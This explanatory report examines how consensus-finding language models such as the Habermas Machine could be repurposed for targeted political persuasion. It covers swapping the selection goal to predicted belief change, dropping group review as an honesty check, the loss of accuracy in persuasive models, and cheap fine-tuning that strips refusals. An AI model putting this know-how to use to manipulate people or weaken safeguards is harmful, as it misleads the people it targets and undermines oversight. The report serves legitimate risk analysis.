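# Retraining Consensus-Finding AI Models for Targeted Persuasion

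## How consensus-finding models work and what keeps them honest

Consensus-finding models are language-model systems that read the written opinions of people who disagree and write a statement those people will endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known examples between 2022 and 2024 to aid structured public discussions like those held by citizens' assemblies. Such a system has to predict from a few sentences what a particular person will accept, then write text that person will accept. Both abilities would also be useful to someone who wanted to move an audience toward a chosen position.

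No known study has carried out the whole conversion of a consensus model to targeted persuasion. It is therefore unclear how easily someone could do it, by further training or just by different instructions, and whether the model's output would still be truthful afterwards. There is evidence on separate parts of the conversion, from both consensus models and similar systems.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example texts. A reward model is a separate model that developers train to predict how people will respond to a text, and it outputs a numerical score. Developers can use a reward model to improve a system's output without training the model that writes it. They generate several candidate texts, score each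 one, and use the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n selection, where n is the number of candidates.

Persuasion is an attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them, and it can be entirely honest. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses people's judgement, for example through falsehood, pressure, or paltering, which is the use of true statements to leave a false impression. People disagree about which persuasion counts as manipulation. Checking whether each sentence is true won't settle it, because every sentence can be true when someone palters.

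Finally, an honesty constraint is anything that keeps a model from asserting what it has reason to think false or from misleading its readers. The definition is deliberately broad and covers trained habits, lines in the model's instructions, and rules about who gets to see the text before anyone acts on it.

### The 2022 model, step by step

The pipeline that later systems built on comes from Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They wrote 152 political questions by hand, had Chinchilla generate 3,500 more in the same style, and then read through all of those, throwing out any that made no sense, rested on a false premise or seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory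 views. That left 2,922 questions on matters like speed limits and food taxes. Altogether 3,211 people in the UK took part, in 746 groups of four or five. For each question a group went through these steps:

1. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, without looking anything up.
2. The language model received the question together with the opinions, and wrote 16 candidate statements.
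3. A reward model read each candidate next to one member's opinion and predicted how far that member would agree with it. It did this separately for every member.
4. A social welfare function, which is a formula that combines the predicted approval of several people into one score for the group, gave each candidate its group score.
5. The members saw the top-scoring candidate, mixed in with statements from other batches or other versions of the system, and rated each from 1 to 7, once for agreement and once for quality.

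The writer and the reward model learned from different ratings. For the writer, the researchers kept candidates that participants had rated as well written and fine-tuned Chinchilla to imitate them, 3,880 texts in all by the second round. They didn't filter these texts by agreement because they wanted the writer to keep producing a variety of stances, from which the selection step would pick one that a given group would accept. The reward model learned from the agreement ratings, which the researchers turned into 10,434 pairs of the form "this person, who wrote this opinion, preferred statement A to statement B". It therefore learned what people with particular opinions tend to agree with, without any labels for whether a statement was true. The whole study cost about £46,000 in participants' pay in 2022.

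The formula in step 4 comes from welfare economics. Write $u_i$ for the predicted agreement of member $i$ in a group of $n$ people. The group score is

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\cdots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

for any $\alpha$ from zero upwards except 1, where the outer exponent would divide by zero. At that one value the score is the geometric mean, $W_1=(u_1u_2\cdots u_n)^{1/n}$.

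$\alpha$ sets how much the score penalises inequality within the group. At $\alpha=0$ the exponents drop out and the score is the plain average, which economists call the utilitarian rule. As $\alpha$ grows, low values reduce the score more, and in the limit only the least satisfied member counts. This limit is the Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for arrangements that leave the worst-off person as well off as possible.

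For example, suppose a group of four has predicted agreement of 6, 6, 6 and 2 with one candidate statement, and 5, 5, 5 and 4 with another. The utilitarian rule picks the first, which has the higher average (5 against 4.75) but leaves one person strongly opposed. The Rawlsian rule picks the second because its lowest score is higher (4 against 2). The intermediate case $\alpha=1$ also picks the second, which scores about 4.7 against 4.6 for the first.

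When Bakker and colleagues ran the same system under three values of $\alpha$ and asked people to rate the results, they found no reliable difference in either average or minimum agreement. The one statistically significant comparison contradicted the theory, with the utilitarian choice doing better on the Rawlsian measure. They suspect that the three rules mostly favoured similar statements, because even the utilitarian version raised agreement among dissenters. Changing $\alpha$, the setting that looks most like a control for fairness, had no visible effect in this experiment, so one should be careful about treating the formula as a protection for minorities.

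### How well it worked

Participants preferred the full system to Chinchilla with prompting alone. In a comparison with 224 people, the full system's statements had higher average agreement in 82% of cases when Chinchilla had only a short prompt, and in 80% when the prompt also contained three worked examples. Once the training data exist, model size matters less than one might expect. A model of 1.4 billion parameters, trained on data that the large model had helped to produce, beat the large prompted model about three times in four.

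The researchers also compared the model's statements with the participants' own opinions. In 78% of cases, people agreed more on average with the model's statements than with the opinions other members had written. When the researchers compared each person's favourite statement with their favourite opinion, the person still agreed more with the statement 65% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the model, because participants wrote their opinions to say what they thought, not to find agreement.

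A more absolute measure is whether the model could produce a statement that everyone in the group at least "somewhat agreed" with. It uses the rounds in which the group started out divided, about half of the total.

| Version of the system | Statements less divisive than the original question | Divided rounds that reached unanimous support |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, best of 16 by utilitarian score | 65.6% | 40.8% |
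| Fine-tuned, one statement with no selection | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Prompted with three examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Prompted without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

The full system brought divided groups to unanimity in 40.8% of rounds, which is impressive for a model of that period. The model in the bottom row, which had no training for the task and worked from a few lines of text, did so in about a third of rounds, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap (35 to 46% and 29 to 39%). Much of the ability to write something a mixed group will accept was already in the pretrained model, and fine-tuning and selection made it more dependable.

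### The Habermas Machine

Most of the same team then built a larger system and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 participants in the UK. The writing model is again a fine-tuned Chinchilla, and a smaller reward model again predicts each person's response from that person's own words, but two things changed.

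One is the way the system adds up preferences. Averaging scores assumes that a 6 from one person means the same as a 6 from another, and it rewards people who exaggerate. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead. The reward model assigns scores $r$ to statements, fitted so that the probability of a person preferring statement A to statement B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The system uses these scores to predict how each participant would rank 16 candidates, then holds a simulated election among the candidates. It counts the votes by the Schulze method, which compares every pair of candidates head to head and follows chains of victories when the results form a cycle. Near-identical candidates don't split the vote under this method.

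The other change is that the participants give feedback. They see several winners of these simulated elections and rank them themselves. Each member then writes a private criticism of the top statement. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements by the same process, and the group ranks those. At the end everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one. In the three main experiments, people chose the revision 64 to 68% of the time. In a control experiment, groups ranked revised statements higher when the system had received their criticisms than when it had not, which suggests that the improvement came partly from the content of the criticisms.

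Tessler and colleagues also compared the system with human mediators. In each of 75 groups, a randomly chosen member received some training, acted as mediator, and was promised a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. These mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with professionals.

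For the question of persuasion, the change in people's own positions matters more. The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the share of members on each side of an issue, from 0 for an even split to 100 for unanimity. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after the sessions. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a separate set of 75 groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population, showed a similar rise in agreement, and on some questions the groups shifted in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for an asylum policy that makes entry easier rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

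So a system whose training rewarded only endorsement also changed what people thought. To test whether it was steering them, the researchers checked whether groups moved further toward a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no statistically significant link. But the estimate was positive and came from a fairly small number of group discussions, so they could have missed a modest effect. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests the convergence came from the mediation process rather than anything peculiar to the machine. In any case, this kind of belief change differs from targeted persuasion mainly because nobody had chosen in advance which position people should move toward.

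### What newer systems have added

Work since 2025 has gone in two directions. Some of it tries to give minorities firmer guarantees. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, point out that the Schulze method is majoritarian at heart. Imagine that the writer produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and everyone regards the neutral statements as interchangeable, the insult wins. They propose a right of veto in proportion to numbers. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the writer draws its statements. A coalition $T$ out of $n$ people can block a statement if there is a set $S$ of other statements that every member of the coalition likes better, and

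$$\mu_D(S) > 1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\epsilon$$

where $\mu_D(S)$ is the share of the writer's output that falls in $S$ and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Setting the tolerance aside, 30% of the group can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of what the writer might otherwise have produced. The insult would fail this test. But the veto measures everything against the writer's own output, and Chooi and colleagues say plainly that this output has to be broadly acceptable to the voters in the first place. Whoever can tilt the writer can tilt the guarantee along with it.

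Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, make the related objection that when a system generates statements first and holds a vote afterwards, the model chooses the options and nobody can see how. Their alternative builds the statement piece by piece. A separate language model stands in for each participant, and at every step the system searches for continuations that keep the text as likely as possible according to the model for whichever participant likes it least. In their tests, this did better for the worst-served participant than the Habermas Machine did. The stand-ins don't need special training, since each can be an ordinary model with the participant's opinion in its prompt.

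The other approach is to do without fine-tuning. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that a Habermas Machine could be built from prompted chatbots such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) uses prompt design to get neutral compromises between opposing views of a place, and reports better results from smaller models than fine-tuning alone gave. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), the reward model itself is a prompted chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads interviews with 90 Americans and predicts how strongly each would support a policy text. Students then revise the text, see how the predicted support changes, and try again. The predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82% of the time, but the interviews had covered the same two policies, and predicting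 reactions to new wording is harder.

There is some evidence that prompting worked less well than fine-tuning. In the Habermas Machine paper's tests, a small fine-tuned reward model outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger model. A forum post titled *habermas machine*, citing the paper's supplement, reports that Gemini predicted people's rankings better than chance but significantly worse than the fine-tuned model on every comparison. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and chatbots have improved greatly since then, so the gap may well have closed.

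Other designs change who takes part. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank them on behalf of absent users. Users can correct their agent later, and a weekly email shows them one thing it has done in their name.

### Where an honesty constraint could lie

The people who built these systems saw the risk of misuse early. Bakker and colleagues stress that they did not train their model to adopt a position or persuade anyone of it. They add that a persuasive system "could learn to present arguments in a manipulative or coercive manner", and name politics, the media and advertising as areas where this might do harm. In the 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues write that an AI mediator must not be used "to manipulate participants into agreement".

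These are statements of intent. Safeguards in the systems themselves could come from four places: the training of the underlying model, its instructions, the goal of its further training, and the procedure around it. "Removing the honesty constraint" means something different in each, and some systems have very little to remove.

**The underlying model.** Companies train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests and avoid false claims. The 2022 team started with a version of Chinchilla that had only been pretrained to predict the next word, so it would continue whatever text it received. Fine-tuning then taught it to write good consensus statements but not to refuse requests, so anyone repurposing it would have no refusals to train away. A system built from commercial chatbots inherits whatever habits the vendor has trained in, and repurposing it would mean weakening those habits or finding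 a request that doesn't trigger them.

The 2022 prompt describes a fictional citizens' jury that has been looking for consensus views on various questions. It lists the question and the opinions, then introduces the view the jury reached after a good debate, which the model writes. The prompt never mentions accuracy, but it does set the task, and someone could change that in a minute. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes in a footnote that asking the Habermas Machine for consensus is a choice, and that a different prompt could have the system bring out disagreement instead. A model heavily fine-tuned on consensus statements may follow a new prompt less readily than a general chatbot would, but where the whole system consists of prompts, editing them is enough to convert it.

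The 2022 model learned from participants' ratings of agreement and quality. The instructions to participants defined a high-quality statement as one that is clear and coherent and gives reasons for its position. Neither rating measures whether those reasons are true, and the model's creators acknowledge that it "is not specifically fine-tuned to produce consensus opinions that are factually accurate". They read through its statements and found them broadly accurate, but nothing in the scoring required accuracy. If all five members of a group share a false belief, a statement that repeats it will probably score well. The Habermas Machine does no fact-checking either, and its creators warn that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

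The goal favours statements close to what the members think, whether or not the members are right about the world, but the winning statement can still be false about the group. In one example from Bakker and colleagues, five people had discussed whether the government should subsidise house prices, and one of them had written a flat no. The winning statement opened by saying that "we" believe it should, then copied one supporter's opinion almost word for word, including a remark in the first person singular. Bakker and colleagues list among their risks that a consensus statement can pass for a unanimous view and hide the minority.

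So rewarding the model for its readers' approval ties it loosely to their existing opinions, though not to the facts. Rewarding it for changing their beliefs instead would remove that tie.

The Habermas Machine's procedure is the closest thing these systems have to a working honesty constraint. Every member of the group sees the same statements, so the system can't tell different members different things. Members also rank the statements and can criticize them, so anyone whose view is misdescribed can object. These objections have an effect. In the first statements, the minority's opinions carried weight in proportion to its size, 29%, and after the round of criticism their weight rose to 36%. Participants also reported almost never feeling unwanted pressure to take a particular view.

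The participants' check on the model is incomplete. A group catches only the errors that one of its members can recognise, and the virtual citizens' assembly skipped the stages at which a real one hears experts and gathers facts. The procedure also assumes that people write what they think. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies participants who instead plant text in their opinions to redirect the consensus or suppress other views. Delegation weakens the check further. On the Habermolt site, agents do the reading and ranking, and a user might learn days later what they endorsed. The agents also may not speak for their users. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents had written without consulting anyone began with the same phrase.

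The procedure is also separate from the model, so training cannot build it in and it can be removed without retraining. The questions and human ratings behind the Habermas Machine are public, so others can train similar models, and they do not have to keep the group, the vote or the round of criticism. Someone who takes the writer and the reward model and sends the result privately to one reader at a time has already removed the strongest check in the system.

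## Changing the training goal from group agreement to belief change

Someone could turn a consensus model into a persuader by keeping its batch of candidate statements and changing the score used to choose among them. How much work this takes depends on which parts of the system have learned something specific to agreement.

### Two rules for choosing a text

Let $C$ be the batch of candidates and $u_i(s)$ the predicted agreement of person $i$ with statement $s$, given the opinion that person wrote. A consensus model chooses

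$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s\in C}\;W\big(u_1(s),u_2(s),\dots,u_n(s)\big)$$

where $W$ is the social welfare function and "arg max" means the candidate with the highest score. In the Habermas Machine, a simulated election takes the place of $W$.

A persuader starts from a position that a sponsor has picked. Write $b_j$ for how strongly reader $j$ supports that position now, on a scale from 0 to 100, and $b_j(s)$ for the same reader's support after reading $s$. The predicted movement is the expected difference, $m_j(s)=\mathbb{E}[b_j(s)]-b_j$, and the persuader chooses

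$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s\in C}\;m_j(s)$$

With several targets, the sponsor can add up the movement of everyone they care about.

Only the persuader's rule includes the sponsor's position. The consensus rule specifies whose approval counts but not which position a statement should take, so a statement can get the top score without changing anyone's mind. The same statement would score zero under the persuader's rule. The persuader's rule also excludes everyone who isn't a target, so infuriating them doesn't lower a text's score.

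### Which parts carry over

The selection step can stay the same because it only sorts candidates by a number. Bakker and colleagues built the 2022 system so that an operator could switch to another welfare function at deployment, and they prepared for this by varying $\alpha$ at random during training. The final goal is therefore a formula that the operator applies after the models have run, and changing it doesn't require retraining the writer.

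The writer is less reusable for persuasion than the selection step. Selection can only find a persuasive text if the writer has produced one, and a consensus writer mostly produces compromises. Tessler and colleagues used a numerical representation of meaning to place opinions and group statements on a line between disagreeing and agreeing with the question. Of the Habermas Machine's group statements, 96% fell within the range of the group's own opinions. These statements had already passed selection, so the writer's full output may range more widely. Still, a consensus writer probably needs a different prompt or further training before it will argue for a sponsor's position that none of the readers holds.

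Nothing in the reward model's design is specific to predicting agreement. With different training data, the same network could predict a change in support.

The 2022 system also fitted its statements to the particular people whose opinions it read, as a targeted persuader would need to. Bakker and colleagues tested this by silently leaving some members' opinions out of the system's input. The excluded members agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less on the 7-point scale than the included members did, while the two groups rated its quality almost the same. Whoever chooses which opinions the system reads therefore has some control over whom the statement suits.

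The evidence on how much the predictor matters differs somewhat between the two systems. For the Habermas Machine, the team compared versions with and without particular components. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues say that the simulated election, which combines the predictor with the vote count, contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. In the 2022 system, fine-tuning the writer had over three times the estimated effect of selection on agreement ratings, but only selection brought more of the divided groups to unanimity.

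The 2026 essay also explains why the Habermas Machine's older predictor did better than an untuned Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team says the main reason is that they had trained the predictor on human preferences collected for this purpose. It had only 1.4 billion parameters, according to *habermas machine*, and learned from participants' rankings of four statements at a time. If the same holds for persuasion, the right kind of human data will matter more than the predictor's size.

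### An invented example

Suppose a sponsor wants people to support a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a city centre. Of three people, A and B oppose the charge and C is undecided. The writer has produced three statements. S1 proposes a limited trial with exemptions, S2 rejects the charge, and S3 argues for it. The numbers below are invented. Agreement is scored from 1 to 7, and movement is the predicted change in support for the charge, in points out of 100.

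| Statement | Agreement of A, B, C | Average agreement | Lowest agreement | Movement of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 0, 1, 1 |
| S2 | 7, 6, 3 | 5.3 | 3 | −1, 0, 0 |
| S3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 2 | 1, 2, 6 |

The utilitarian rule picks S2, which has the highest average. The Rawlsian rule picks S1, because its least satisfied reader is happier than the least satisfied reader of S2 or S3. A persuader aiming at C picks S3, which moves C by six points. S3 comes last under both consensus rules, so a consensus model would discard the text the sponsor wants.

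Suppose the sponsor keeps the old agreement predictor but sets the system to ignore A and B. C's predicted agreement is 5 with S1, 3 with S2 and 4 with S3, so the system still picks S1, which moves C by only one point. People often agree with a text because it repeats what they already think, and such a text does little to change their beliefs. To pick S3, the system needs a predictor trained on data about how people's beliefs change.

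The Habermas Machine experiments suggest that people can endorse a group statement without changing their views. After each round, Tessler and colleagues asked participants which text best expressed their current view. In two thirds of cases, participants chose the final group statement over their own original opinion. Yet they reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in only 30% of rounds, and they reported no change in 60%. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may also endorse a group statement because they think the process was fair.

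Participants' agreement with the final statement gives some information about how their positions changed. The more strongly participants endorsed the statement, the more the initial positions of others in their group influenced their later positions. A model that predicts agreement might therefore be a rough guide for someone who wants to move people toward the middle of their own group. It would be less useful for moving them toward a position chosen from outside the group.

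The existing sessions can't easily supply the missing data either. The researchers recorded positions only before and after a whole session, in which each person discussed three questions and read several statements on each, so one can't tell which text caused a given change. Training a predictor of belief change requires recording a person's support beforehand, the particular text or conversation, and their support afterwards.

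### The closest test so far

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected this kind of record for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. Christopher Summerfield, who had worked on both consensus models, was one of the senior authors. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political positions balanced between left and right.

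Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them of that position, and afterwards everyone rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is how many points higher the average final rating was among participants who had this conversation than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

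In the second experiment, the researchers tried two ways of training open-weight models, whose parameters are public, to persuade people. The first used supervised fine-tuning to train a model to imitate 9,270 especially persuasive conversations. The second closely resembles the selection step of a consensus model. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how a reply would affect the person's belief, given the dialogue so far. At every turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

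The researchers tested both methods, separately and together, on the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model. Without persuasion training, these models had an average effect of 7.3 points. In the accepted version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that selection by the reward model added 2.32 points, while imitation added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

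Every model in this comparison, including the untrained ones, was told to persuade, so about three quarters of the final effect was present before any training for belief change. None of the models had been trained to find consensus, so the study tests the new goal directly but provides little evidence about the effect of starting with a consensus-trained model. Such a model might persuade less well because it leans toward compromise, or its earlier training might make no difference once the prompt has changed.

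Imitation may have failed for at least two reasons. First, earlier work on summarisation showed that a model trained to imitate examples can learn to reproduce them, poor ones included, at the expense of the real objective. Bakker and colleagues had avoided training their writer on consensus statements by human experts for this reason. Second, some conversations may have succeeded by chance, because the person was easy to move or careless with the slider rather than because the argument was good. Selecting the most successful conversations selects for such people as well as for good arguments. The reward model had six times as much data, which should have helped it distinguish good arguments from chance.

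The small model gained the most in practical terms. With the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from about 6 points to 9. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model, and conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model was itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so at every turn a much larger commercial model chose from at least a dozen drafts written by Llama. It is unclear from the experiment whether a small predictor would choose as well, though the Habermas Machine's 1.4-billion-parameter predictor gives some reason to think it might.

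### Why strong models gained less

Selecting replies by predicted belief change had little effect for commercial models. It made no measurable difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, where the system chose among 20 replies instead of 12. The pooled gain across both experiments was 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8.

A simple model shows what might have happened. Suppose the true effects of the candidate replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the predictor's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with those effects. Choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates then improves the expected effect by

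$$\text{gain}=\rho\,\sigma\,c_n$$

where $c_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.63 for 12 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20. Generating more candidates therefore helps slowly. If the replies are nearly all alike, $\sigma$ is small and even a perfect predictor has little to choose from.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. Commercial developers train their models heavily, which may make the models' replies more consistent. They also think their method understates what selection can do, because all the candidates at a given turn came from the same prompt. Candidates written with different strategies would vary more.

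The formula applies to consensus models too. The variety of stances in the 2022 writer's training data would also help someone selecting for persuasion, if enough of the candidates argued for the sponsor's side.

### What a change of instructions achieved

The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only an instruction to "be as persuasive as you can". Others described techniques from research on persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, produced an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt.

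That is nearly the same gain as the reward model gave the open-weight models, and several times what it gave the commercial ones. The prompt is a few lines of text, whereas training the reward model took tens of thousands of conversations. Two of the psychological techniques did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length. They might work better for human persuaders, whom people may find more empathic.

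Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information explains much of the difference. They counted the factual claims in each conversation and found that prompts that led to more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

This explanation fits the prompts better than it fits the reward model. In the open-weight models, selection by the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point of the 2.32-point gain. This calculation is crude, because a relationship found across prompts may not hold for selection by the reward model. But it suggests that the reward model selected for something besides the number of facts, and the study doesn't establish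 what.

### Conversation and static text

The persuasion results above come from conversations, while a consensus model writes a statement that people read. To compare the two formats, the researchers gave some participants a 200-word persuasive message instead of a conversation. GPT-4o's message had an effect of 6.1 points, and its conversations had an effect 2.94 points larger. For GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, the message had an effect of 6.9 points, and the conversations' effect was 3.60 points larger. The paper reports these advantages as 41% and 52%, although its figures for GPT-4o give about 48%, not 41%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained.

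In a conversation, a model can answer a person's specific objections and present many more facts. A consensus model with a new training goal but the same format would lack these advantages. For the model to persuade through conversation, its writer would have to produce replies instead of group statements, and its predictor would have to score each reply based on the whole dialogue.

Language models can still write persuasive static text without special training. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) showed 25,982 Americans short messages on ten policy issues. Twenty-four language models wrote most of the messages. The average effect for a model of average size was 5.77 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but each doubling in size added only about 0.9 points, and some models with 7 to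 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the best commercial models of the time.

The larger models' advantage seemed to come from basic competence. Once the researchers controlled for whether a message was coherent, on topic and on the assigned side of the issue, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. They had trained the open-weight models on just 10,000 general instruction-following examples, with no attempt to make them persuasive. Consensus models already write coherent, relevant text, so a converted one would mainly have to learn to take the assigned side.

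Six points or so in a survey is therefore a reasonable first guess for the effect of a converted consensus model that still wrote static statements. Neither study selected static messages by predicted belief change, so it is unclear how much training for belief change would add.

### The cost in accuracy

To see how accuracy changed, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated well with the automatic ones (0.84). But all 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker for the other models.

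Overall, 81% of claims counted as accurate. The changes that made models more persuasive mostly lowered that share:

| Change | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the reward model, open-weight models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, open-weight models | +0.26 (not reliable) | +4.9 |
| Information prompt | +2.29 on average | −16 in the March 2025 GPT-4o |
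| GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |

The information prompt made some of the best persuaders much less accurate. With this prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. A model that has to make 25 factual claims in a short conversation probably runs out of accurate ones.

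The two versions of GPT-4o differ because of training that OpenAI did for its own purposes and hasn't described in detail. That training changed both persuasiveness and accuracy more than the researchers' reward model did in any comparison. An operator who picks a newer or older version of a chatbot may therefore affect its honesty more than one who changes the selection rule.

Selection by predicted belief change reduced accuracy relatively little, which is mildly reassuring about the change of goal itself. But best-of-n selection only picks among replies that the model might have written anyway. Training the model directly to raise the predicted score could push it toward text it would otherwise rarely produce, and the researchers didn't test that.

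Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims are a by-product rather than a cause of persuasion. When they instructed the large Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary information prompt, but its persuasive effect did not increase (it fell by 0.73 points, within the range of chance). Across all the conditions in the study, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive for a given total number of claims.

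This evidence is helpful but limited. The instruction to fabricate added only 2.5 percentage points of inaccuracy, so it is a weak test of what fabrication can do. The comparison across conditions is a correlation between averages, which could miss a few well-chosen falsehoods that had a large effect. But if the by-product account is right, a persuader with enough true claims could stop making false ones and lose little persuasive power.

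The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most effective settings. They used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the highest expected effect, given the language model, prompt, training and personalisation. Personalisation added less than half a point on average. In these conversations the effect averaged 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. The models made 22.5 factual claims per conversation, 30.0% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average condition. The preprint gave slightly different figures (26.5 points, 22.1 claims and 29.7%), but the main findings on training and prompting were the same. The best models in the study date from early 2025, so current ones may well be more persuasive.

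### Which inputs are scarce

Computing is a small part of the cost of the change. The reward-model method generates about a dozen drafts of each reply and scores each one. An 8-billion-parameter model can write the drafts on a good laptop, and the researchers trained their predictor through OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service. The other obvious expense is supervised fine-tuning of the model that writes the drafts, but this did not reliably make it more persuasive.

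Data on belief change are harder to get than data on agreement. When a participant in the 2022 study rated six statements, Bakker and colleagues could turn the ratings into as many as 15 comparisons. They also asked for each rating twice and discarded a third of the people who supplied training data because their answers were too inconsistent. A persuasion experiment yields only one change per person and issue, because people can't unread an argument. The researcher therefore can't repeat the measurement and can't easily separate the effect of the text from chance.

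The average conversation in the 2025 study lasted nine minutes, so 56,283 of them would take about 8,400 hours. At the £15 an hour that Bakker and colleagues paid, participants' time would cost roughly £127,000, excluding the surveys before and after and the recruitment platform's fees. A political campaign, a large company or a government could easily afford this, but an individual enthusiast probably couldn't. Simulated audiences might replace some of the human participants.

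A newcomer also can't download the raw data, as they can for the Habermas Machine. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld their raw conversations to protect participants' privacy and released only aggregated data and code, so building a predictor of belief change like the one from 2025 would require new experiments. A sponsor with a strong commercial chatbot has little reason to run them, since the information prompt made such models more persuasive than the reward model did and needed no data.

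## How fine-tuning weakens refusals and honesty

A sponsor who only selects among a model's drafts leaves the model unchanged. But retraining the model changes parameters that also hold the behaviors its developers trained in, so some of those behaviors may disappear even if nobody is trying to remove them.

People often use the word "safety" for both refusal and honesty. Refusal means declining a harmful request, such as one for help with a crime, while honesty concerns what the model asserts when it answers. A model can have either without the other. For example, one that refuses every dangerous request may still tell a customer that a faulty product is fine. Honesty is more relevant to persuasion, because arguing for something like a congestion charge is a legitimate task that a chatbot has no reason to decline. Its willingness to refuse harmful requests therefore does little for the people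 who read the argument.

### Loss of refusals

*Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that refusals are cheap to remove. Training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through the company's own fine-tuning service cost less than $0.20 and made the model follow nearly any harmful instruction. Meta's Llama 2 also lost most of its refusals. Ten examples with no openly harmful content had much the same effect on both models, so a filter that looks for harmful training text would have missed them. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the refusals, but less.

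Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report that harmless data weakened refusals much more. They retrained two open-weight chatbots, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, on 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests in a standard test that Llama complied with rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen's rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Some versions had first received extra safety training and refused every request in the test. After retraining on the same 100 examples, they complied with 60% to 86% of the requests.

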